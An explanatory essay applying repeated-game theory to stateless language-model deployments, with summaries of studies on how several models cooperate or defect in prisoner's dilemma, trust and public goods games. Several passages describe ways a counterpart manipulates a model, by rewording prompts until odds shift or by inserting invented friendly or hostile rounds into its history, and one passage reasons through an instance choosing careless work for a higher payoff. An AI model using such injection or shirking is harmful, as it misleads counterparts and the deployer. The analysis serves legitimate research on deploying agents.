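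Frequent releases also have a benefit. According to Wolitzky, when observers see a player's actions imperfectly, its reputation eventually wears away. But Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson have shown that if the player has a small constant chance of being replaced in each round, the guarantee holds from any point onwards. The guarantee is calculated as if the initial chance of a committed player were multiplied by the chance of replacement. With one release every 90 rounds on average and a 1% chance that each is the never-yielding kind, the starting chance is 1 in 9,000. That can double 13 times without exceeding 100%, whereas 1% can double only six times.

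Observers can also learn how often the instance works carefully without learning when it does so. The instance sees each document before deciding how to translate it, so it might be careful with short documents and careless with long ones. A law firm with a long, important contract would want to know how carefully the instance translates long documents, as well as how often it is careful overall. Luo and Wolitzky study this problem in *Marginal Reputation*, where opponents see the long-run player's actions but not the private signals behind them. The player can therefore earn a reputation for how often it takes each action, but not necessarily for when. Luo and Wolitzky show that the player can still secure its commitment payoff under certain conditions, including that observers can tell the possible committed strategies apart statistically.

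The firm must also know how good its checking is. *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring* (Deb and Ishii, 2025) gives examples in which opponents are unsure how the signals they see relate to the long-run player's actions. The player can then earn much less than its commitment payoff, even if opponents think it might be committed. Similarly, a firm that can't tell whether its reviewer catches mistakes may not be persuaded by a long run of clean reports.

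### The absent-minded driver

A policy chosen in advance is useful only if the instances keep to it. Game theorists have studied a similar problem with a single decision maker. A driver has to pass two identical exits on the way home and, on reaching one, can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4 and passing both is worth 1. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he can expect

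4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The driver's expected payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Always continuing gets him 1 and always leaving gets him 0, so randomising helps even though he has no opponent. He needs to act differently at the two exits, and he can only do that by randomising.

Piccione and Rubinstein posed the puzzle, which arises when the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders his plan. If he planned always to continue, he might reason that he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving would be worth 2 on average and continuing would be worth 1. Even the best plan, continuing with probability 2/3, seems open to revision. Under it he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so the exit in front of him is the first with probability 3/5. If he holds that probability fixed and chooses a new *p* for this exit and any later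 one, 1/3 would be better than 2/3.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. At an exit, the driver decides only what to do there. If he expects to follow the plan at the other exit, leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, so its expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The two choices are worth the same, so he gains nothing by departing from the plan. *The Forgetful Passenger* restates the conclusion that the optimal decision at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage.

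An instance is in a similar position, since it can't tell session 5 from session 50. But the driver has no opponent, so the reassurance doesn't carry over to a policy that works by influencing a counterpart. Suppose an instance of the translation service considers only its current session. Careless work gets 1.5 and careful work gets 1, and one more careless job among hundreds will hardly change the firm's estimate. By that reasoning, the instance should be careless. Every other instance would reason the same way, and the firm would soon learn that the service is never careful.

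If the instance instead treats its choice as the choice of all instances, which run the same policy on the same kind of input, it has reason to keep to the plan, because carelessness across all sessions would lose the firm's business. An instance therefore abandons its plan when it decides for one session, whereas the driver keeps to his plan when he decides for one exit and is tempted away from it when he decides for both.

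Whether an instance is tempted to depart from the fixed policy depends on the game. In Chicken, a model that holds firm against a yielding supplier gets 4 and would get 3 by yielding, so no instance has a reason to depart from the policy. The same is true of defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. A trustee that has committed to honouring trust, however, can gain in a single session by breaking that commitment. An owner who wants reliable translations should therefore instruct the model to translate carefully rather than to maximise the service's profit in each session.

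### Getting the odds right

A mixed policy also needs a way to produce the intended odds. An instruction such as "be careful with 77% of documents" doesn't fix them at 77%, because no instance has a record of what the others did. The actual frequency depends on the model's next-token probabilities, which vary with the text of each document. A counterpart that notices this can reword a request until the odds move in its favour. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so a model only slightly more likely to be careful than careless would be careful every time.

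The deployer can avoid these problems by having its software, rather than the model, draw a random number before each session and send the instance one of two sets of instructions. The odds are then exact and don't depend on the document, and the instance needs no memory. But a firm that can resubmit the same document will do so until it gets the careful version, as with the price quotes, unless the software makes one draw per document and keeps the result.

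Without an outside draw, the only way to find out the odds is to run many sessions and count. By the two-sided Hoeffding inequality, 738 sessions are enough to measure the frequency to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 are enough to measure it to within one point. The sessions should use the kinds of documents the firm sends, because the odds may differ between kinds.

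A policy of always being careful doesn't need a random draw, and it still works well when the model makes occasional mistakes. If the model aims to be careful every time but fails on 2% of documents, the law firm still needs only about seven documents to conclude that the odds are better than even.

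## Measuring how actual models behave without history

A law firm can estimate how likely a translation service is to do a careful job by counting how many of its jobs were careful. The service's owner can make the same estimate before any firm sends a document, and has good reason to, because training may give a model a probability of careful work that nobody chose.

### A test procedure

The test below works for any stage game with a short list of actions.

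1. Open many fresh sessions with the prompt that the deployment actually sends, including a typical message from the counterpart. Count how often the model takes each action.
2. Work out which strategy pays the counterpart most against those odds.
3. Open new sessions and play that strategy in them.
4. Compare the model's average payoff with a reference payoff chosen beforehand.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a counterpart who may drop a session and open another until she likes the result.
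6. Repeat the whole test with reworded prompts, and report the worst result as well as the average.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, carried out versions of the first two steps. They put the same question to each model in 50 separate calls, estimated its probability of cooperating from the answers, and calculated the payoffs that any opponent could reach against it. Fifty calls give a rough estimate. A model that cooperates in all 50 may have a true probability as low as 94%, and the estimate for one that cooperates in half of them has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

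Step 3 uses new sessions because the first batch contains chance patterns that would distort a loss calculated from it. Suppose a model plays matching pennies with 50/50 odds. In 100 sessions it will usually show a small lean, and a tester who calculates the loss from those same sessions will report about 0.08 units a round on average. When she plays against the lean in new sessions, she wins nothing. New sessions can also reveal a leak. If the model becomes more cautious after the counterpart starts exploiting it, some information about earlier sessions is reaching the prompt.

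Step 4 needs a reference payoff because the same result can look mild or severe depending on the comparison. In the shop's prisoner's dilemma, a model that cooperates 36% of the time gets 0.64 a round from a counterpart who always defects. That is 0.36 less than it would get by always defecting, and 2.36 less than it would get from mutual cooperation. A deployer should state which comparison the reported loss uses.

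Steps 5 and 6 are there because a real counterpart can retry and reword her requests. Rewording needs the same care as step 3, because the worst of 20 wordings will look worse than it is unless the tester runs it again.

The counterpart in these tests can be a script. To check whether records matter, a tester can add a second counterpart with access to every transcript, such as another language model that chooses its own approach. If the second counterpart scores higher than the script in the prisoner's dilemma, the tester missed a leak or a wording that it used.

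### When every session is a first round

Pal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B on a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the shop's. They called the two actions L and R to avoid reminding the models of the famous game, and asked for a single letter with no explanation. They also told the models that the interaction would last several rounds. Each model chose an action in five situations: the first round, and a later round after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

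A stateless instance only faces the first of these situations. Four of the models cooperated in all 50 first rounds, and Gemini cooperated in 41. If a deployment kept sending them this first-round prompt, a counterpart who always defected would average between 4.28 and 5 a round.

The other four situations show what the models would do if they could see the previous round. The last two columns below, calculated from the counts that Pal and colleagues report, give the long-run average of a counterpart who always defects.

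| Model | Cooperates in a first round | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after mutual defection | Defector's payoff, no history | Defector's payoff, last round visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 of 50 | 0 | 50 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 of 50 | 0 | 21 | 4.28 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 50 of 50 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 of 50 | 13 | 28 | 5 | 2.72 |

GPT-4o plays grim trigger, so a defector exploits it once and then gets a payoff of 1 each round. Claude defects after being exploited, but it cooperates again after a round of mutual defection, so the defector alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1. GPT-5's rule is close to Claude's.

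Pal and colleagues calculate that if the models can see the last round and the game goes on forever, each of the five rules cooperates fully with a copy of itself, and no opponent can average more than the payoff of 3 a round that this yields. If the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, only the rules of GPT-4o and Llama are still equilibria. In a stateless deployment, none of the five models could carry out its rule, because it could not see the last round.

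### Why the measured odds differ so much

Other measurements of models without history give very different rates of cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four games once each against every model in the set, and told each model to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. All except GPT-4o defected almost every time, as theory predicts for a single round. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games, whereas Pal and colleagues had found that it cooperated in all 50 first rounds.

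A third study helps to explain the gap, because it varied one thing at a time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested seven openly available models, ranging from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, in four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma;
- a trust game in which both players choose at the same time;
- a public goods game, in which three players each decide whether to put a point into a pool that grows by half and pays out equally to all;
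- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and the player who made it takes a further 2 from the other.

Two or three copies of the same model played each game for up to 500 rounds. Every copy could see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and Liu and colleagues ran each setting three times. The prompt included the round number, a 99% chance of another round, the goal of maximising the long-run total, and a statement that the other player would see this round's choice later. That statement was false when the history length was zero, because the other copy saw no past rounds either, but it is true of the opponent a stateless model would meet in practice.

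When the models had no history and were told to reason before answering, they cooperated between 2.7% and 81.7% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. When Liu and colleagues asked for only the action, without reasoning, the range was 87% to 100%. The table shows what a counterpart who always defects would earn against models that cooperate at these rates, using the shop's payoffs.

| Model | Cooperation with reasoning | Defector's payoff | Cooperation without reasoning | Defector's payoff |
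|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.7% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 5.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.0% | 2.44 | 100% | 5.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37.2% | 2.49 | 100% | 5.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.3% | 2.69 | 93.8% | 4.75 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4% | 2.90 | 87.0% | 4.48 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 54.4% | 3.18 | 100% | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.7% | 4.27 | 100% | 5.00 |

The payoffs in the table are only a guide, because the models chose under different ones: 200 each for mutual cooperation, 100 each for mutual defection, and 300 and 0 when one exploits the other. The rewards in the paper don't fit those payoffs. Two copies of Mistral-7B that cooperate 81.7% of the time should average about 182, but Liu and colleagues report 167. The cooperation rates are therefore safer to use than the rewards.

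Two of the studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, and their results agree when the model answered without reasoning. It always cooperated in Pal and colleagues' first rounds, where it could give only a letter, and with no history when Liu and colleagues barred reasoning. When it reasoned first, its cooperation rate fell to 36%. A shop that turns on a model's reasoning mode to improve its answers may therefore unintentionally change how often the model cooperates.

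Reasoning explains only part of the defection, since Gemini 3 Flash still defected when Tewolde and colleagues ran it without any. Their prompts described a single game and told the model to maximise its own points, and an instruction like that can be enough to make a model defect. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to their neutral prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always. "Try to get more points than the other agent" did the same to four of the five models, while "Be a saint" made four of the five cooperate whatever had happened. Across the nine such sentences that Pal and colleagues tested, some models moved from one end of the scale to the other.

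The stakes also matter for some models. Pal and colleagues made cooperation less rewarding step by step, and GPT-5 came close to always defecting, while Claude kept the same rule until the pair no longer gained anything from cooperating. In games announced as exactly ten rounds long, only GPT-5 defected in the last round. The other four models passed up a gain for which nobody could have punished them. A tester therefore can't assume that a model cooperates because it expects to meet its counterpart again.

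Cooperation depends on the game as much as on the wording, so a deployer can infer very little about one game from a result in another. In the trust game with zero history, Liu and colleagues' seven models cooperated between 0.2% and 14.5% of the time with reasoning, and at most 9.8% of the time without it. These rates pool the two roles, so they don't separate how often a model offers trust from how often it honours it. In the traveler's dilemma, Llama-3.3-70B made the cooperative claim 96% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B made it 2.1% of the time.

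### Playing against an exploiter

In Liu and colleagues' zero-history condition, each model played a copy of itself that also saw no history. No opponent in that study tried to exploit a model without memory, so the losses above are calculations. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They ran four models from OpenAI and Google for 20 rounds against a script that always defects, with the shop's payoffs. Some of the models received the game's history in their prompts and some did not.

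The models with history, the control group, all cooperated in the opening round, but their cooperation rate dropped to 4% in the next round and stayed low. Over the first 14 rounds they cooperated 16.8% of the time, so the script averaged about 1.67 points per round. The models without history cooperated 34.4% of the time, which gave the script about 2.37. Their rate varied between 25% and 42% with no downward trend, because they had no record showing that they were losing.

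Even that group was not entirely stateless, because Monoli and colleagues asked half the models to write a reflection each round and included these in later prompts. The models with neither history nor reflections cooperated exactly 50% of the time, which would fit two of the four models always cooperating and two never cooperating. The script then averaged 3 points, the same as under mutual cooperation, and the models averaged 0.5. The results imply that the models with reflections but no history cooperated about 19% of the time, so a model's own notes can partly substitute for a record.

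The main experiment tested memory loss in the middle of a game. From round 14, Monoli and colleagues deleted the opponent's defections from some histories and cut others to the last three or seven rounds. They expected cooperation to recover, but it fell by 4.4 to 7.0 points. They conclude that a model keeps defecting after the evidence for doing so is gone, because its own earlier statements of strategy remain in the prompt.

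The results support only part of this. Cooperation also fell by 5.4 points in the control group, whose histories were left intact, so the drop can't be attributed to the deletions. Among the models that never had a history, the change ranged from −0.7 to −6.0 points, so differences of a few points are within the noise. Cutting the history to three rounds could hardly have helped anyway, since those rounds contained three more defections. The supported part is that deleting the defections did not restore the higher cooperation rate of the models without history. A deployer who clears a transcript but leaves an agent's notes in place should not assume that the agent has started afresh.

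Tewolde and colleagues also measured a loss in single games. They rescaled payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time, averaged −0.13, worse than if everyone had defected. The other five models averaged between 0.09 and 0.14, partly at its expense. They then simulated a population in which users move to the models that score best. Against the resulting population, GPT-4o's average fell to −0.34.

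None of the four studies tests a stateless model against a counterpart that keeps records. This omission matters little in the prisoner's dilemma, because if the model's odds of cooperating stay fixed, no record-keeper can beat a script that always defects. It matters more in games where the counterpart has to learn the model's odds first, and most when the counterpart can choose its wording. The nine sentences in Pal and colleagues' study came from researchers, but a counterpart with a year of transcripts could search for the sentence that works best on a particular model.

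### What one round of history changes

With one round of history, all seven models Liu and colleagues tested cooperated at least 99% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate rose from 2.7% to 100%.

Seeing past moves can't explain all of this jump. In the opening round, a model with a one-round window has the same empty record as a model with no window. Yet six of the seven models reached 100.0%, which allows at most one defection across three long runs, so nearly every opening move must have been cooperative, including Gemma's. The two prompts differ in the number of visible rounds they announce. The zero-history prompt also shows an empty record in round 300, and a model may respond to that oddity differently than to an empty record in round 1. Either difference could have changed the odds of cooperation.

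When both copies open by cooperating, each sees a record with no defections and keeps cooperating. The high cooperation rates therefore don't show whether these models would punish a defector. Pal and colleagues provide better evidence, because they asked each model what it would do after being exploited, and four of the five always defected.

One round of history was not always enough. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rose to 100% with one round, while Gemma stayed at 0.1% and reached 51% only with two. In the traveler's dilemma, Llama-4-Scout fell from 35% with no history to 0.4% with one round, then rose to 99% with two.

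### Longer histories

Liu and colleagues' main finding is that cooperation often declined as the window of visible past rounds grew. They classify cooperation as staying at 95% or more in 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and as declining in the other 18. The largest fall was GPT-OSS-120B's in the trust game, from 92.7% with two rounds visible to 7.3% with 80. The smallest was Mistral-7B's in the same game, from 37.8% to 34.8%, which is weak evidence of a "curse". One of the 10 combinations classified as stable, Qwen in the trust game, dipped to 90% at an intermediate window size. In the trust game, no model fell below its rate with zero history, so at worst a longer window returned cooperation to about that rate.

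Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to old defections. One defection provokes a retaliation, and both stay visible for up to 80 rounds, affecting every later choice. With a window of two rounds, they soon stop being visible, and the copies can start afresh. The models' written reasoning fits this account. As the window grew, words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer, while words about risk and betrayal stayed about as common.

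To check that the content of the history was responsible, and not its length, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the most recent ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation.

| Model, trust game | 80 real rounds | 40 real, 40 invented | 2 real, 78 invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 31.6% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 11.6% | 87.9% |
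| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 10.6% | 84.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 13.5% | 36.3% |

Since the prompt stayed the same length, the invented rounds must have caused the recovery. A counterpart able to insert 78 friendly rounds into Llama-3.3-70B's record could therefore raise its cooperation from 7% to 97%, even with the two latest real rounds still visible. Invented defections reduce cooperation. In the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time when all the invented rounds were friendly and 3.1% when some of them showed both sides defecting.

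Reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 rounds visible in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. Liu and colleagues present this as the largest of seven such drops, but for each model they picked the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most. Reasoning increased cooperation in other games. For example, Gemma contributed 53% of the time in the public goods game with reasoning and never without it.

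Liu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on 1,751 samples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation rose from 50% to 99.9% in that game, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma. However, 98% of the samples had ended in cooperation, so the training may have taught the model to cooperate as much as to think ahead. They report the model's results only against copies of itself, and a game against a defector would show whether it can be exploited.

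### Players with unequal memories

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing one-sided records with mixed pairs, in which one copy of a model saw two rounds and the other saw 80. In the trust game, the short-memory copy cooperated more than the long-memory copy in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Llama-4-Scout's short-memory copy cooperated 32% of the time and its long-memory copy 4%. Each mixed pair cooperated less than a pair of short-memory copies and more than a pair of long-memory copies.

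So the player with the fuller record took advantage of the other, or at least trusted it less. But the short-memory copy was always player 1, and the two players in this trust game have different payoffs. Player 2 may have had the stronger temptation to defect, so part of the gap could come from the role. Swapping the memory windows would have shown whether it did.

Results were less clear-cut in the three-player public goods game. When one short-memory copy of GPT-OSS-20B played with two long-memory copies, it contributed 38% of the time and they contributed 5%. Llama-4-Scout showed no such gap, and its mixed groups contributed about 90% of the time, more than groups of three short-memory copies (83%) or three long-memory copies (46%). Repeat runs also varied a good deal. For three long-memory copies of GPT-OSS-20B, Liu and colleagues report a contribution rate of 5% in one table and 21%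 in another.

Even two rounds of memory are enough for tit-for-tat or grim trigger, so none of these short-memory players was in a stateless model's position.

### Memory among different models

Most of the results with history come from games between copies of one model, which share habits and tend to open the same way. Tewolde and colleagues paired different models. Each player saw the last three rounds, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. On their scale from 0 to 1, the average payoff was 0.07 in single games and 0.59 in repeated games. It reached 0.99 after a simulated shift of users towards the best-scoring models, because the models that spoiled cooperation lost their users. In the prisoner's dilemma, showing players two or four rounds instead of three, or changing the chance of continuing to 70% or 90%, made little difference.

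Two other arrangements did better than repetition before the shift. Letting players hand their decision to a mediator whose rules everyone could read averaged 0.70, and letting them sign contracts that attached payments to particular actions averaged 0.80. Each match-up ran only three times, so the averages over all models and games are more reliable than the result for any single pair.

The models did much worse when they met a new partner each round and saw that partner's record with other players. The average payoff was 0.32 when the record covered only the partner's own games, and 0.23 when it also covered the games of the partner's earlier opponents. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the last round. But they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record.

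## Giving the model something to condition on

A policy needs some record to treat an honest customer differently from a cheat. The shop can put anything from a single bit to a full history in the prompt, and it can also act on its logs without telling the instance anything. A record in the prompt doesn't guarantee cooperation, though, since longer histories often reduced it between copies of the same model.

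### One public bit

Suppose the shop's software keeps one bit for each customer, a record that is either "clean" or "broken". It starts as clean and switches permanently to broken as soon as either side defects. The customer and the instance both see the bit at the start of each session. They cooperate while it is clean and defect once it is broken.

This is the repaired form of grim trigger, so the discount factor threshold is again 1/2, and above it the equilibrium holds under small shocks to payoffs. The instance doesn't need information about who defected, when or how often.

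One bit would also make credible the law firm's threat to stop sending documents after a careless translation. The threat failed because the next instance would still work carefully, so the firm had no reason to stay away. If the instance can see that an earlier one was careless with this firm, and its policy is to be careless whenever it sees this, then the firm is right to stay away. A service owner might not want to give this instruction, since after one careless translation the service would have to do bad work for that firm if it came back.

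Software also makes mistakes. The shop may record a claim as false when the parcel really was damaged. If the bit wrongly flips with probability *e* in each round, the threshold rises only to 1/(2(1 − *e*)), or 0.51 when *e* is 2%. The larger effect is that every relationship eventually breaks down. With d at 0.9 and *e* at 2%, each side averages 2.69 a round instead of 3.

The software can limit the damage by resetting the bit after two rounds of mutual defection. A customer who defects gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds. She values those losses at 3.42 today, so the shorter punishment still deters her. Each side then averages 2.93. Resetting after one round would reduce her loss to 1.8, which is too little to deter her.

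Clearing records too readily removes the incentive to cooperate. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) analyses agents who interact once when young and once when old, with a single bit of stigma linking the two encounters. That bit can discipline behaviour without any deeper history, but if the system clears every record, strategic agents always defect.

### How many rounds to show

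Instead of a bit, the software could show the instance the last few rounds, much as existing products do when they continue a stored conversation. Barlo and colleagues prove that the number of rounds patient players need depends only on how close they want to get to their target payoffs, so the same number works for every target above the floor and every high enough discount factor. The published version, *Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2016), extends the result to floors calculated with randomised punishments, if players can randomise in every round.

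Showing the model more rounds is not enough by itself. In an example from Barlo and colleagues, two players, here called Ann and Bob, take turns exploiting each other in the prisoner's dilemma, so each averages about 2.5. They see the last ten rounds and are supposed to defect forever if those rounds show any break in the pattern.

If the pattern broke ten rounds ago and has held for the nine rounds since, the rule requires both players to defect. But if it would have been Ann's turn to be exploited, she can cooperate instead, which gives her 0 this round rather than 1. The break then drops out of view, the ten visible rounds fit the pattern, and she goes back to averaging 2.5, so she won't carry out the punishment. Letting the players resume the pattern after this history only moves the problem back by one round, and repeating the fix eventually removes all punishment.

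Mutual cooperation is easier to protect because both players defect after a defection, and no single player can turn a round of mutual defection into one of mutual cooperation. Barlo and colleagues rely on this in their general construction for two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each cycle of play opens with at least two rounds of mutual cooperation followed by a round of mutual defection. Players who see that opening know they are on the agreed path and can ignore everything before it.

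Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009) showed in *Repeated games with one-memory* that one round of recall is enough when the players have many actions to choose from, because they can encode the whole history in their latest actions. For example, a shop that pays vouchers to the cent could pay 10.00 to a customer in good standing and 10.01 to one with a bad record. The next instance of the model could then tell the customer's standing from yesterday's voucher. In games with few actions, one round of recall may not support any efficient outcome, however patient the players are.

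The instance also has to see its own side's past moves. Barlo and colleagues discuss a model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which one long-lived player faces a series of short-lived ones, who condition only on the other side's past moves. With limited memory, the only equilibria in that model are those of the one-shot game.

A short window may still leave the model exposed when several counterparts work together. According to *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall*, players with long recall can coordinate in ways an opponent with shorter recall cannot detect, and so push that opponent's payoff below the floor that would apply if they acted independently. A ring of buyers with a shared archive could do this to a model whose window covers only the last week.

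### When less detail works better

Showing the instance the full record of a limited number of recent rounds can also remove its reason to punish. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, study lenders who each meet a given borrower once, much as an instance meets a customer once. They show that if lenders see every outcome from the borrower's last *K* rounds, no lending occurs in any purifiable equilibrium.

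Suppose the record covers ten rounds (*K* = 10) and a borrower's only default was ten rounds ago. It will disappear from her record after today, so she has as much to lose from a new default as a borrower with a clean record, and she will repay. A lender who can see this lends to her, which shortens her punishment from ten rounds to nine. The same reasoning then applies to a default nine rounds ago, then eight, until no punishment is left. Bhaskar and Thomas find that if the record covers only one round, lending fails however the record is summarised.

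A coarser record solves the problem. Lenders see only whether the borrower has defaulted in the last *K* rounds. Borrowers who are about to clear their record would repay a loan, while those who defaulted recently would probably default again, because they face a long exclusion anyway. A lender who can't tell them apart turns them all away if *K* is large enough. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that this equilibrium is purifiable, because everyone strictly prefers to follow it.

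"Large enough" can mean dozens of rounds. In the shop's trust game with d at 0.9 and almost no honest failures, one round of exclusion is enough to deter the customer, who gains 0.5 by exploiting a refund and loses 1 in the next round. But under the paper's conditions, an instance that weighed each session on its own merits would decline a flagged customer only if the flag lasted at least 55 rounds. Customers in the first 28 rounds of a 55-round flag would exploit the trust, and those in the last 27 would honour it. With a shorter flag, at least half would honour it, and the instance would have no reason to refuse.

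The shop can avoid such a long exclusion by instructing the model to follow the flag instead of judging whether the customer is likely to behave today. An instance that follows this instruction can punish for one round and then stop.

The customer also has to start the chat, which may help. Bhaskar and Thomas find that a coarse record can support full efficiency if the party who wants to be trusted has to initiate the interaction at a small cost. Borrowers with bad records have more reason to apply for a loan if they intend to cheat, so lenders are right to suspect those who apply.

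Many record systems delete old information by design. In the United States, credit agencies must remove the flag for a Chapter 7 bankruptcy after ten years. Bhaskar and Thomas cite studies finding that the person's credit score and access to credit then jump, which suggests that lenders lose the information. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo argue in *Memory and Markets* that deleting records can keep trade going. In their model, sellers' quality changes over time, and when average quality is low, unlimited records always cause trade to break down. Welfare in the model is highest when good records are kept for a short time and bad ones for a long but limited time.

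### Records that the counterpart shows

The shop doesn't have to store anything if its customers carry their own records. At the end of each session, its software could give the customer a digitally signed receipt to present next time. She can't alter a signed receipt, but she can choose not to present it.

If every customer has dealt with the shop before, a customer with a bad record gains nothing by withholding her receipts. Customers with clean receipts show them, since this has no downside and gets them trusted. The instance can then infer that anyone who shows nothing is hiding something, and decline. The receipts therefore work as well as the shop's own records would.

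Newcomers make this inference unreliable because they have no receipts either. If the instance trusts people without receipts, a customer can exploit a refund, throw away the receipt and come back as a newcomer, which gives her 1.5 in every session. If the instance declines everyone without a receipt, no one can become a trusted customer.

One compromise is probation, in which the instance refuses a newcomer's first refund claim, whatever she says, and trusts her from the second session on. At a discount factor of 0.9, this keeps customers from discarding their records, because starting over lowers their payoff next round by 1 and exploitation gains them only 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, probation has to last two rounds. Bhaskar and Thomas note that in models where partners can leave and start again elsewhere, new relationships must similarly begin with an uncooperative phase.

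This arrangement makes every honest newcomer wait, and a cheat can get around it. If she can open ten accounts at once and serve probation on all of them together, she has ten refunds to exploit after one round.

*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2023) studies a more selective kind of deletion. A long-lived firm sells to a series of one-time buyers and can erase any sale from its record at a small cost. Buyers see the remaining sales but not how many are missing or how old the firm is. Honest firms always supply high quality and never erase anything, while the others do whatever is most profitable. In a stateless deployment, the record-keeping customer is in the firm's position and the model's instances are in the position of the one-time buyers.

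Pei proves that when firms are expected to last long enough, an opportunistic firm's average payoff is close to its floor in every equilibrium, even if opportunists are rare. Because bad sales are erased, customers can judge a firm only by the length of its good record. If honest firms usually have long records, a short one looks suspicious, and a new firm must wait a long time before customers trust it fully. But an opportunistic firm will supply quality only if each good sale improves its prospects noticeably, so that wait can't be too long. These two requirements conflict when firms last a long time.

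A simplified example shows the effect of lifespan. Suppose that 95% of customers are honest and the other 5% always cheat and always delete the evidence. If honest customers stay for ten sessions on average, one in ten honest sessions starts with an empty record, and an empty record belongs to an honest customer 66% of the time. If they stay for 1,000 sessions on average, the figure drops to 2%. In the trust game, the instance gains by trusting an empty record only if honest customers stay for fewer than 19 sessions on average.

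The shop could ignore records altogether and face a population that is 95% honest. Pei analyses this kind of remedy by letting the honest type commit to showing only part of its history. Hiding information this way raises the firm's payoff only when honest types are common, and no disclosure rule gives an opportunistic firm more than it would get if nobody disclosed anything.

People remove unfavourable records in practice. Pei cites a study by Nosko and Tadelis in which 99.3% of eBay reviews were positive although many buyers were dissatisfied. Sellers can get a complaint withdrawn by paying the reviewer or threatening to sue.

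*Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) extends the analysis to large groups whose members change partners and can erase entries from their own records. If members stay long enough, they defect almost all the time in every equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. A member with a long clean record has nothing left to gain by cooperating, and when members stay a long time, many reach that point.

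Some cooperation survives at intermediate lifespans, but only if defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. The shop's payoffs meet this condition, since defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. In the equilibrium that Pei constructs, members cooperate with some probability until they have one cooperative act on their record, and always defect after that. If members stay for ten rounds on average and value each round at 0.99 of the one before, Pei's formulas imply that only about 10% of all moves are cooperative.

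### Tokens

A customer can also carry a token as evidence of good conduct. The economist Narayana Kocherlakota argued in "Money is Memory" (1998) that money serves as a record. Bhaskar and Thomas summarise his argument as saying that money and unlimited memory play equivalent roles. Someone who has earned money must have provided something for it, and can't spend the same coin twice.

Suppose the shop gives each customer one token. To get a refund on her word, she stakes the token, and the software returns it if her claim turns out to be honest. If she doesn't stake a token, the instance declines, so it only needs to see whether she has staked one today. A customer who exploits a refund loses her token and can never again get a refund on her word, so she will be honest if d is at least 1/3, as under grim trigger.

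Giving a customer more than one token makes things worse. With three, she can exploit two refunds without penalty and still have one left, so she will be honest only when she is down to her last token.

Tokens can also restore turn-taking. The shop's model and the courier's scheduling agent lost half their possible joint payoff because neither could rely on the other's choice of a morning or afternoon collection. If the software passes a token between them after every collection, and whoever holds it gets their preferred time, each side averages a payoff of 1.5 without the instance needing to know what happened yesterday.

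Bhaskar and Thomas also cite Wiseman's (2015) result that money can sustain greater efficiency than memory when memory is limited. One likely reason is that an old event drops out of a ten-round window, while a token stays with its holder until she spends it.

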